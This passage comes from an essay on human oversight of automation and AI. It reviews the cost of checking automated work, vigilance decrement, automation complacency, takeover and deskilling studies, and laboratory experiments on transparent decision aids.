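Here C is the time and effort needed to check one piece of automated work, which means reading, understanding and judging it. R is the time and effort needed to repair one piece, D is the time and effort needed to do the task by hand, and p is the share of pieces that need repair.

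In the illustration, checking an item (C) takes 1 minute and doing it (D) takes 4. If a repair means doing the item again, R is also 4, and the condition is met as long as fewer than 75 percent of the items need repair. With 5 percent wrong, an average item takes her 1.2 minutes instead of 4. The operator in Ephrath's 1980 study would fail the condition however good the computer was, because someone who works out every answer herself and then spends a minute checking the computer's answer needs 5 minutes per item, compared with 4 without the computer.

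The condition applies to one item, so an operator can save time on every item and still have too many items. It also leaves out the mistakes she misses. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, proposes a second break-even figure for these mistakes, which is the time saved per task divided by the number of additional errors per task that get through. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors in every hundred tasks, the figure is 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes. The tool is worth using only if an error that gets through takes less than ten hours to deal with later.

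Lijo applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with management consultants, on a task the experimenters chose because the AI model did it badly. Consultants working alone took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5 percent of them got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and some instruction in using it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60 percent were right. Measured by time alone, the tool saved 11.5 minutes, or 30 percent, but it also led to about 25 more wrong answers per hundred. It therefore saved time overall only if someone could later catch and undo a wrong answer in under about 47 minutes.

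Both calculations suit tasks that the operator could do herself. For the doctor with the Polish records, D is very large, so the translation program easily meets the break-even condition, but this does not show whether she can recognise a bad translation.

### Judging can be easier than doing

Both arguments are weaker when judging a result takes much less effort or skill than producing it. A navigator may need ten minutes to find a safe route through a crowded anchorage, but only one minute to confirm that a proposed route avoids every ship and shoal.

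*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of AI models on professional tasks, reports that for a set of 220 office tasks, such as preparing a report or a spreadsheet, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do one and 109 minutes to review one, or about 27 percent as long. The experts estimated their own working times, and other experts checked those estimates. Software measured the review times as graders assessed the work.

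They then consider an expert who asks the model for one draft, reviews it and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × time by hand

Here w is the model's win rate, the share of its drafts that graders preferred to an expert's work. The model needs only a few minutes, so the arrangement saves time if w is higher than about 27 percent, which is the time needed to review a draft divided by the time the expert needs to do the task. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5 percent, which gives an expected time of about 464 minutes, an hour longer than working without it. With o4-mini, at 29.1 percent, the expected time was roughly the same as working without a model. With GPT-5, at 39 percent, it fell to about 360 minutes, making the expert 1.12 times as fast.

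Some of these assumptions underestimate the models. Patwardhan and colleagues treat every losing draft as useless, although graders most often described GPT-5's losing drafts as acceptable but weaker than the expert's. Lijo calculates that if repairs took no time, GPT-5 would make the expert about 3.6 times as fast. Even a perfect model that answered instantly could make the expert only 404 / 109, or 3.7, times as fast if every review still took 109 minutes. Newer models may win more often, but they can't exceed that limit unless their work is also quicker to review.

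Other assumptions are too generous. One is that the review finds every problem, yet two expert graders agreed on which piece of work was better only 71 percent of the time. The calculation also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis. Graders found such mistakes in roughly 3 percent of GPT-5's failures.

The figures are good evidence against the idea that checking must take as much effort as doing, at least for work that can wait a couple of hours for a review. The objection is therefore strongest against Miller's argument, where the operator is capable but busy. It applies only partly where the limit is skill, because people can recognise some faults in work they couldn't produce. The doctor might notice that a translated prescription gives a lethal dose, but she couldn't tell a plausible wrong dose from the right one. Where the limit is precision, the objection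 holds only if there is time to check. A fighter pilot can judge after landing whether the collision system pulled up too early, but not in the moment before it acts.

### A good display can replace searching

Miller's argument treats information about the machine as extra work for the operator. But an operator who is responsible for a machine already has to look for that information, and a good display may save more attention than it takes. The Boeing pilots whom Sarter and Woods studied had to gather data from several screens and work out what the data meant. With a good display, a navigator may need ten seconds to read why her ship is turning, instead of a minute to compare radar and chart.

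Lijo's mathematical model of checking estimates the possible gain. It assumes that a worker looks for an error in a draft, that the chance she hasn't found it falls exponentially with time, and that she stops when another minute of checking is no longer worth it. In his example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 to repair, and causes a loss of 600 minutes if it gets through. If 10 percent of drafts are wrong, the ideal checking time is about 12 minutes per draft, and an error gets through in 0.85 percent of drafts. If a better layout halves the average time needed to find an error, the checking time falls to about 8 minutes and half as many errors get through, which would be impossible if transparency only added to the worker's load. Nobody has yet tested this prediction on people.

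The gain depends on what the operator would have done without the display. If she would have searched for the information anyway, the display saves her time. If she would have trusted the machine and moved on to another task, reading the display is extra work, although she may catch more errors.

A display can considerably reduce the conflict caused by the attention limit, and it can supply some of the knowledge missing because of the skill limit. The operator of the resin vessel no longer has to remember the temperature curve if the screen shows the correct range for each minute. Bainbridge saw two problems with relying on such screens. First, a computer that can calculate the correct range can also compare it with the actual temperature and sound an alarm, so it isn't clear what the operator adds. Second, if the computer has the range wrong, the screen will be wrong too, and the operator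 can't discover this from the screen. Bainbridge also speculated that operators might learn less about the process from a display so clear that they never had to think about it.

A display helps an operator least with overseeing precise adjustments. It can show her how close the resin is to a dangerous temperature, so she can judge the overall result, but she still won't have time to follow ten adjustments a second.

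### Partial checks may be enough

An operator doesn't have to check everything to provide some oversight. The operator in the illustration has 40 minutes available each hour for 60 items. If 5 percent of the items are wrong and each repair takes 4 minutes, she can check about 33. The other 27 go out unread, with an average of between one and two wrong items among them every hour. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of an error, which may be trivial for a mistyped address on a newsletter but are serious for a wrong dose of insulin.

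A reviewer can catch more errors if she knows where they are likely. In a small experiment by Lijo, an AI model reviewed financial briefs with one planted error among nine figures, and could look up a limited number of those figures in the companies' filings. It caught 32 percent of the errors with one lookup, 48 percent with three, and all of them with nine. A single random lookup would have found the error only about 15 percent of the time, so the model chose better than chance. Lijo tested one AI model on 25 faulty briefs for each number of lookups, so the percentages may not carry over to people.

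Partial checking also depends on a good estimate of how often the machine is wrong. In another part of the experiment, 30 percent of the briefs contained an error, but Lijo told the reviewer that only 3 percent did. The reviewer then skipped most of its lookups and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of the briefs. When he told it the true rate, it let no wrong figures through.

An operator needs a lot of evidence before she can safely stop checking altogether. In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85 percent of drafts are wrong. To be 95 percent confident that a machine is that reliable, someone would have to check 352 of its drafts and find no errors. A company that wants to save its operators this work must therefore have someone do much of it first, and begin again if the machine or the type of task changes.

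Partial checks mainly help with the attention limit, because they let an operator spend her limited time where it matters most. They can also help with precision if someone examines a sample later, without time pressure. An engineer could take an hour to reconstruct one second of the resin controller's decisions and find a faulty rule, though too late to save the batch it spoiled. Sampling also helps with the skill limit by making it affordable to bring in someone who has the skill. A hospital could pay a Polish-speaking physician to examine one translated record in twenty to learn how often the program makes serious mistakes. A doctor treating a patient would then know the error rate, but not whether that patient's record contains a serious mistake.

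## Studies of monitoring, takeover and lost skill

Sampling a machine's work is useful only if the operator keeps looking and notices errors. Psychologists began to study this during the Second World War, when British airborne radar operators over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more German submarines as their patrols went on. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on monitoring by tank crews, the operators were extensively trained and obviously motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

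### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth gave participants the seemingly easy job of watching a six-inch pointer move around a circle like a clock hand, one equal step every second, and reporting whenever it skipped a step. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about one in every hundred steps. Some participants watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

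Participants missed more skips after the first half-hour. The National Academies chapter reports an initial drop in accuracy of about 10 percent and a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. People who took the break returned to their original level, while those who carried on did not recover. Another group had to listen for a telephone while they watched, which made them worse overall. The only call came after an hour, with a message to try harder, and their detection then rose sharply. Mackworth also told some participants to expect more skips while an aircraft on a second display crossed a danger zone, but this warning made no difference.

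Researchers call the decline the vigilance decrement and have found it in many other tasks. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, includes results from three laboratories. People in these studies detected about 67 to 85 percent of signals at the start and roughly 10 to 20 percentage points fewer by the end. Since they were already missing signals at the start, many of the misses were not due to time on the job.

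Researchers still disagree about why people detect fewer signals as a watch goes on. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people become more reluctant to report a signal, which is known in signal detection theory as a change in response bias. Jane Mackworth and Taylor concluded that year that people become less able to tell a signal from the background, which is a loss of sensitivity. Jerison and Pickett, also in 1963, suggested that people sometimes stop attending to the display. Such lapses are hard to tell apart from a mixture of the other two changes, because someone who isn't looking reports neither real signals nor false ones.

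The cause matters for display design. A clearer signal should help an operator whose sensitivity has dropped, but one who has looked away from the display needs something to draw her attention back to it. An operator who has become reluctant to report signals may be right to hold back, since the National Academies chapter suggests that participants may be learning how rare the signals are.

The decrement also depends on the task, and tends to be larger when events come quickly and smaller when signals are strong. In some complex tasks, with up to 36 places where a signal could appear, people watched for hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. People who train with frequent signals also do better later, even when signals become rare. Mackworth's half-hour is therefore a poor guide to how long a particular nurse or navigator can keep watch, especially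 since a skipped step is over in a second while a ferry stays on the radar for many minutes.

### The workload of watching

Psychologists long assumed that monitoring a machine took little mental effort. One theory held that repetition makes people withdraw their effort and respond mindlessly. *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003) tested this theory by asking students how demanding they had found a monitoring task.

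Sixty-four students played the part of quality inspectors in an electronics factory for 50 minutes. Twenty times a minute, a picture of a part appeared for a fifth of a second, showing a large dot with a smaller dot on each side. In a good part, both small dots were 1 centimetre from the large one. In the one part in twenty that was damaged, one of them was 1.5 centimetres away. Half of the students pressed a key for damaged parts. The others pressed it for every good part and did nothing for damaged ones. Supporters of the mindlessness theory had designed this second routine to make people respond without thinking.

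Detection declined in both groups. Their average NASA-TLX scores were almost identical, although the second routine should have felt less demanding if the theory were right. Both averages were near the upper end of the scale, while other students, who sorted playing cards by suit for four minutes, gave scores near the lower end. The inspectors also reported more worry and distress than the card sorters did, and less engagement with the task.

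The card sorters worked for less than a tenth as long, so some of the difference in workload may come from session length. In a closer comparison, Helton, Warm and colleagues (2010), in *Cerebral Lateralization of Vigilance*, measured oxygen levels in the brains of people on a 12-minute watch and of people who looked at the same displays without having to report anything. Brain activity was higher in those who had to monitor the displays.

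Neither experiment measured how much capacity the monitors had left for other work. Secondary tasks give more direct evidence. In studies that the National Academies chapter cites, how fast people responded to an extra signal depended on how quickly events arrived in the task they were monitoring, which suggests that both tasks drew on the same capacity. A manager therefore can't assume that an operator sitting quietly in front of a screen has attention free to read a machine's explanations. A time study that counts only the minutes spent on individual checks would also miss the effort of waiting for something to go wrong.

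Ephrath and Curry's results with pilots suggest that watching a slow, steady process is probably easier than inspecting 20 brief pictures a minute. However, an approach to landing lasts only minutes, and pilots know to pay attention during it.

### Complacency as a matter of attention

Most operators have other work besides watching a machine, and they often check reliable automation too little, a tendency researchers call complacency. Automation bias is a closely related tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the aid did not flag it. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of the two tendencies and explained both through attention.

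On their account, complacency occurs when an operator has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. For example, a pilot might steer by hand while a computer manages the fuel. She sees the result immediately if she neglects the steering, but nothing happens if she neglects the fuel gauges while the computer is working, so she has good reason to pay more attention to the steering. When the computer eventually makes a mistake, she may fail to look at the gauges in time or look at them without taking in what they show.

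Parasuraman and Manzey found automation complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. The word "complacency" is slightly unfair because it suggests a careless attitude that a better operator would not have.

### When missing a failure is reasonable

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed failure is not enough to show complacency. An operator can't look at every instrument at once, so it makes sense for her to look less often at the ones that seldom show anything new. She will then miss an occasional failure even if she divides her attention as well as anyone could. To call her complacent, a researcher has to show that she looked less often than an ideal operator would have.

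A calculation with invented numbers shows how an operator can seem complacent even when she is checking too often. A pump fails once in every 1,000 hours on average, and a gauge shows the fault for ten minutes before the batch is spoiled. Each look at the gauge takes the operator away from other work for 20 seconds. To be sure of catching the failure, she has to look every ten minutes, which comes to 6,000 looks, or about 33 hours of work, for each failure. If it takes 10 hours of work to replace a spoiled batch, she is better off not looking. Even looking once an hour takes more time than it saves, but she will miss five failures out of six, and an experimenter who counts only her misses will call her complacent.

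If the pump failed every 100 hours instead, catching each failure would take only 3.3 hours of looking, so she should check the gauge every ten minutes. She should check the reliable pump's gauge just as often if a missed failure could cause an explosion.

The argument justifies the operator's behaviour but not the organisation's reliance on her. If the plant has named her as its protection against pump failures, and she sensibly spends her time on other tasks, the plant has no protection. Telling her to watch the pumps more closely would only take her attention away from tasks that need it more.

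Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to calculate the ideal way to monitor a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. In their model, the best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was, so high reliability did not justify looking less often in that simulation. When they applied the model to results from earlier experiments, people with constantly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently. But their monitoring improved over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it worse. It is therefore still difficult to say how much of the poor monitoring in such experiments is the operator's fault, though it is much easier to show that operators miss failures.

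### Taking over after a failure

An operator who notices a failure still has to take over. The best-known evidence on this is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, which statistically combined the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

Onnasch and colleagues ranked the degrees of automation in each experiment from lowest to highest, ranked the results in the same way, and calculated how well the two orders agreed. A value of +1 means a measure rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means it fell with every step. They treated conditions that did not differ significantly as tied. The table gives the averages for the four main measures.

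| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation | Results of individual experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | Better in 12, no relation in 3, worse in 1 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | Worse in 5, no clear drop in 4 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 | Lower in 6, no relation in 4, higher in 2 |
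| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Lower in 5, no relation in 4, higher in 2 |

More automation generally improved results in normal operation and worsened them when people suddenly had to do the task themselves. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. The correlations use only the order of the results, so they don't measure how much better or worse people did.

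The workload result is the weakest of the four and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. This casts some doubt on the idea that automation relieves operators, although the result may partly reflect the method, which counts any nonsignificant difference as no difference.

The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses an action. The correlation was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, but the second figure comes from at most three experiments, because the others did not measure performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues think that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, and they recommend giving operators some part in that choice wherever a takeover would be critical. They also checked whether clearer displays reduced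 the effect and found no sign that they did, but they had too few experiments to rule it out.

A takeover after a complete breakdown differs from the oversight that Article 14 describes. The operator in these experiments has to go back to doing the task by hand, whereas a nurse overseeing a ranking program mostly has to spot a wrong ranking while the program seems to work normally. Poor takeovers are a reason to worry about her too, but they don't measure how many wrong rankings she would catch.

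### The dispute over professional work

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that these results apply to complex work. The participants were students in all but four of the 18 experiments, and many had learned the task only a few hours before. Of the other four experiments, one found that airline pilots in a full simulator performed better under normal conditions with more automation. Another found that military personnel who planned routes for unmanned aircraft performed worse with more automation. The remaining two, one of them with air traffic controllers, found no relation. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers also measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no relation there either.

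Jamieson and Skraaning also ran an experiment in which licensed nuclear plant operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scale simulator, with four degrees of automation for their procedures. The degree of automation made no significant difference to the operators' performance or workload. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, whereas in laboratory studies it falls on average. This result challenges the claim that more automation reduces awareness. But their summary includes no measure of how well the operators took over after a failure, so it doesn't show that professionals avoid the drop in performance when automation fails.

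After Jamieson and Skraaning published the experiment in full, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who supported the meta-analysis, made a similar point in a 2020 reply, arguing that the experiment was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. They criticised the kind of automation it used and how it assessed situation awareness, and they thought it might have had too little statistical power to detect an effect.

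The two sides also disagree about whether "degree of automation" is a useful idea. David Kaber, a human factors researcher, accepted that predictions based on levels of automation had been inconsistent but wanted to refine the levels instead of abandoning them. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that more than six decades of work had produced little that designers can use. As an example, they cited a US aviation report on several airlines that wrote rules around a fixed ranking of automation levels. The airlines later dropped the ranking because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in many ways, with no single order from less to more automation.

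The airlines' experience gives good reason not to expect a single number to predict how a crew will perform. It doesn't settle whether crews that leave more of the work to the machine will struggle to take it back. Few experiments have tested professionals after a failure, so laboratory results are still the main evidence on that question. Designers of nuclear control rooms have reason to treat those results as a warning that crews may struggle, rather than a prediction that they will.

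### Evidence of lost skill

Takeover experiments usually last a few hours, so they can't show what happens to people who leave a task to a machine for months or years. Bainbridge predicted that operators would lose skills they no longer used. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss among doctors.

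In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor watches. Four centres in Poland introduced such a system at the end of 2021 and used it for some examinations but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared the examinations doctors did without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those they did without AI in the three months after.

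Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. All of the doctors were experienced, so the decline was not due to beginners failing to learn.

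The study was observational and had no comparison group of similar centres without AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. For example, the centres carried out more examinations in the second period, and busier doctors may have been less thorough. It is also puzzling that doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Either the loss of skill was larger than the benefit of the AI, or the patients or working conditions had changed in ways the adjustment did not capture.

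Even if the AI caused the decline, three months is a short time for an expert to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the marks and searched less actively without them. They might recover quickly from such a change of habit. A randomised study that followed doctors for longer, with some never using AI, could help separate these explanations.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flying, such as tracking their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose thoughts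 wandered more from the flight while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks. The study did not follow the pilots over time, so it can't show how much skill they had lost.

The mental tasks are more worrying for oversight, because a supervisor rarely needs to move the controls but does need to know where the aircraft should be and to recognise when an instrument is wrong. The colonoscopy study measured how well doctors found adenomas without the AI, so it leaves open how well they judged the AI's marks. A doctor who searches less actively might still be good at dismissing a mark on a harmless fold, but she would be less likely to notice an adenoma that the AI had failed to mark.

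Lost skill can also change which limit the automation relieves. At first, the bilingual clerk can easily check the translation program's work. But if she spends ten years only approving translations, her command of the language may fade until she is closer to the doctor who knows no Polish. The program then supplies a skill she no longer has, while the company still relies on her to catch the program's mistakes. She could keep in practice by translating one letter in ten herself, but she would then be doing a tenth of the original work again.

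## Laboratory experiments on transparent decision aids

Psychologists at the University of Western Australia have repeatedly tested whether operators who can see a machine's reasoning spend more attention reading it than they save. Most of the evidence on monitoring and takeover doesn't answer this question, because it concerns people who had to watch a machine or replace it. In the Australian experiments, a program recommends a decision and waits for a person to accept or reject it. In most of them, people who saw more of the program's reasoning used its advice more accurately, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. These results are the most direct challenge to Miller's claim that an operator has to give up either full awareness or relief from work.

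### The uninhabited-vehicle task

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 undergraduates send uninhabited vehicles on 200 missions. For each mission, the screen showed a map with a search area and two vehicles, which could travel by air, land or water. The participant had to choose the better vehicle.

Each vehicle had scores for how long it would take to arrive, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it would use, and lower scores were better. Each mission had a weight for each score. In an easy mission, one score might carry 80 percent of the weight, so the participant could almost ignore the others. In a hard one, two scores might carry 45 percent each, so she had to compare the vehicles on both.

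The map also showed four symbols for conditions such as rain, each with a number for its effect on one of the scores. A condition mattered only if its symbol lay on a vehicle's route, and every mission had one, two or three such symbols.

A decision aid called the Recommender made the same comparison. It presented the vehicle it calculated to be better as Plan A and the other as Plan B. Participants had up to 25 seconds to choose between them. On a quarter of the missions, Plan A was the wrong choice because the Recommender had missed a relevant condition, miscalculated its effect, or both. Participants knew the Recommender was only "reasonably reliable". After each mission, they learned whether its advice and their own choice had been right.

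Each participant did 100 missions with a plainer display and 100 with a fuller one, and the experimenters varied which came first. The plainer display, which roughly matches Level 1 of the SAT model, had a table with taller rows for the scores that carried more weight. The fuller display, which covered all three levels, also marked the better vehicle on each score and showed the Recommender's calculation in bar graphs. Symbols above each bar showed the conditions the program had taken into account, with the amount it had added or subtracted for each.

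Suppose arrival time carries 80 percent of the weight in a mission. Vehicle 1 needs 30 minutes and vehicle 2 needs 34, but rain on vehicle 1's route adds 10 minutes, so vehicle 2 is better. The Recommender omits the rain delay and recommends vehicle 1. A participant using the plainer display can find the mistake only by noticing the rain on the map and adding the delay herself. The fuller display shows her a 30-minute bar with no rain symbol above it, which she can compare with the map.

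In 10 percent of the missions where the Recommender's advice was right, it made a mistake too small to affect the choice. Participants therefore had to judge whether a mistake affected the choice, rather than reject Plan A as soon as they saw anything wrong in the graphs.

### Higher accuracy without better error detection

In these experiments, a hit is accepting right advice and a correct rejection is rejecting wrong advice. (In the earlier example of the nurse, a hit meant rejecting a wrong ranking. Swapping the labels does not change her sensitivity.) Both are correct decisions, so a change in overall accuracy can come from either. In an invented example of this, an operator receives 200 recommendations, of which 150 are right and 50 are wrong.

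| How she works | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a plainer display | 120 of 150 (80%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| With a fuller display | 135 of 150 (90%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 165 of 200 (82.5%) |
| Accepting everything unread | 150 of 150 (100%) | 0 of 50 (0%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |

The fuller display raises the operator's accuracy from 75 to 82.5 percent, but she accepts 20 wrong recommendations with either display. She could also score 75 percent without looking at the screen, so a decent score doesn't prove that an operator is checking the recommendations.

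Her sensitivity (d′) rises from about 1.1 to 1.5, where a false alarm now means accepting wrong advice. Her response bias is

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

and a negative value means that she leans towards agreeing with the machine. It goes from about −0.29 to −0.51. She has become better at telling right advice from wrong and also readier to accept whatever she is offered. For wrong advice, the two changes cancel out. If her bias had stayed where it was, the gain in sensitivity would have let her reject about 34 of the 50 wrong recommendations instead of 30.

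Whether she has improved therefore depends on what she is there to do. The 15 additional good decisions help a company that wants as many as possible, but they don't make a hospital safer if it relies on her to stop dangerous recommendations.

### What the fuller display changed

The results of the 2024 experiment follow this pattern closely. The table shows averages for all 131 participants.

| Measure | Plainer display | Fuller display | Partial eta squared |
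|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% | 0.34 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% | No significant difference |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 | 0.16 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 | 0.18 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds | 0.09 |
| Workload, rated from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.07 |
| Trust, rated from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.05 |

Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in a measure that the change of display explains, excluding variation attributed to other sources, such as lasting differences between participants. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large.

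Participants had more to look at on the fuller display, but they decided a second faster and found the missions slightly less demanding. The table lists the workload difference as medium because many people's ratings moved in the same direction, but they moved by only about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft put the difference at 0.16 to 0.20 of the standard deviation between people, which is small. Even so, the decrease contradicts the prediction that additional information must add to workload.

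The fuller display raised overall accuracy from about 82.5 to 86.5 percent, almost entirely because participants rejected fewer of the program's correct recommendations. In each block of 100 missions, they wrongly rejected about 7 of the 75 correct recommendations with the fuller display, compared with 10 or 11 with the plainer one. They caught about 18 of the 25 wrong recommendations with either display.

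The fuller display did not help most when the advice was wrong, even though that was when it contained an error to find. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft suggest that people may not always study such displays closely enough to verify the advice. Alternatively, the graphs may have made it easier to confirm right advice than to refute wrong advice, because a complete row of symbols looks reassuring at a glance, while a missing symbol is easy to overlook. The experiment did not record where people looked, so it can't separate these explanations.

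About half of the participants also saw a label saying that the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned in training meant 90 and 60 percent. Showing the labels made no overall difference to accuracy, time or workload, but participants responded differently to each one. They accepted 91 percent of right advice labelled "highly confident" and 87 percent labelled "somewhat confident", but rejected only 64 percent of wrong advice labelled "highly confident", compared with 74 percent labelled "somewhat confident". They also decided faster and reported less workload when the label was "highly confident", while their sensitivity hardly changed. The labels therefore changed how willing people were to agree, much as a warning changed the nurse's willingness to reject rankings.

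This was a reasonable use of the labels, because only one in ten "highly confident" recommendations was wrong. But using them this way is dangerous if the program is confident because it lacks a piece of information, and the fuller display did not significantly reduce that danger.

Confidence information had worked better in McGuirl and Sarter's 2006 experiment, in which pilots made decisions about ice on an aircraft. Pilots who received this information were less likely to follow wrong advice. But Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft point out that the aid was right only 25 percent of the time when its confidence was low. A pilot could do well by rejecting all low-confidence advice, and some reported doing so. In the vehicle task, low-confidence advice was still right more than half the time, so the same strategy would have failed.

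### Reliable advice, short deadlines and a second task

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) varied how often the Recommender was right. They assigned 193 participants to four groups, which combined a reliability of 65 or 90 percent with a display of medium or high transparency. The medium display included bar graphs of the final scores, and the high one added the calculation behind them. Participants had up to 60 seconds for each of 120 missions. They also had to say whether the Recommender's information was accurate, and they got credit for a hit only if they answered correctly and accepted the right plan.

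With high transparency, the hit rate rose from 88 to 94 percent and the average time for a correct decision fell from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds. Workload on the NASA-TLX fell from 57.6 to 53.0. As in the 2024 experiment, correct rejections did not change significantly.

The high-transparency display was especially useful when the Recommender was often wrong. People with the medium display scored fewer hits in that condition, but people with the high-transparency display did equally well at both levels of reliability. They could apparently judge a recommendation on its merits without having to rely on the Recommender's record. This is good evidence that transparency can reduce under-reliance.

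The high-transparency display gave no matching protection against over-reliance. Among people who used it, those with the less reliable program rejected 76 percent of its wrong plans, while those with the more reliable one rejected 65 percent. These figures are rough, since a participant with the 90 percent reliable program saw at most 12 wrong plans. But the drop is what we would expect from Moray and Inagaki's argument about sensible monitoring, because checking is less useful when mistakes are rare. Many automated systems are right far more than 90 percent of the time, so their operators have even less reason to study each explanation.

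Time pressure also limits how much a transparent display can help. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. With the shorter limit, participants used the advice less accurately and reported more workload. Higher transparency improved accuracy, trust and usability ratings, but it did not offset the harm from the shorter deadline. Correct decisions in the 2024 experiment took about 11 seconds on average with a 25-second limit, so the 12-second limit probably left many people with no time for a second look. The result supports a modest version of Miller's argument. Reading a good display may take less time than solving the problem, but it still takes time, and people under time pressure process the display less well.

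Miller's operator is short of attention because she has other duties. Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft came closer to her situation in a 2023 experiment that added a second task with no automation. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, higher transparency in that experiment made people use the advice more accurately and biased them towards agreeing with it, but made no difference to decision time or workload. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, add that transparency did not make up for the accuracy people lost by having a second task. The fuller display evidently neither overloaded participants who were already busy nor relieved them.

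### Paying for checks and reminding people to make them

The experiments described so far inferred checking from people's decisions. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) made checking observable by giving participants a calculator for verifying the advice, with a small financial penalty for using it. The researchers also used payments to make some decisions riskier than others.

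On high-risk missions, people verified more advice, rejected more of the wrong advice and reported a higher workload. Better oversight therefore took more effort in this case, and people were willing to make that effort when it mattered. Those with a more transparent display used the calculator less and, unlike the others, did not take extra time on high-risk missions. Their decisions were no more accurate, and their workload was the same.

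Overall accuracy didn't suffer when people checked less, so the display may have replaced some of the calculator's work rather than made people complacent. If so, it really reduced people's work. Designers should still be cautious about removing the extra time that people spend on risky decisions. That time may be unnecessary when a display answers the question, but in this experiment risk also made people better at rejecting wrong advice.

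*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) used a version of the vehicle task to test whether telling people to study the display more closely would help. When a participant's trust in the program was inappropriate, a message told them to take time and check the display carefully. Higher transparency again improved accuracy, speed, workload, trust and usability, but the message did not improve accuracy or increase the benefit of the fuller display. This bears on Article 14's requirement that overseers remain aware of over-reliance, since a reminder during the task is about as direct a way of creating that awareness as a designer could choose.

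### How consistent the results are

The table compares the effect of higher transparency in three laboratory experiments. In each, people accepted more of the correct advice, but their rejection of wrong advice did not change significantly.

| Experiment | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Time for a correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024 | 86% to 91% | No significant change | Faster |
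| Gegoff and colleagues, 2023 | 88% to 94%, on a stricter definition | No significant change | Faster |
| Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025, first experiment | 88% to 92% | No significant change | No significant change |

The gain in Tatasciore and Loft's experiment on time pressure also came more from accepting right advice than from rejecting wrong advice. Results were worse in an experiment that Bhaskara and colleagues published in 2021. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that people given higher transparency in that experiment agreed with the program more, rejected less of its wrong advice and were less able to tell right advice from wrong.

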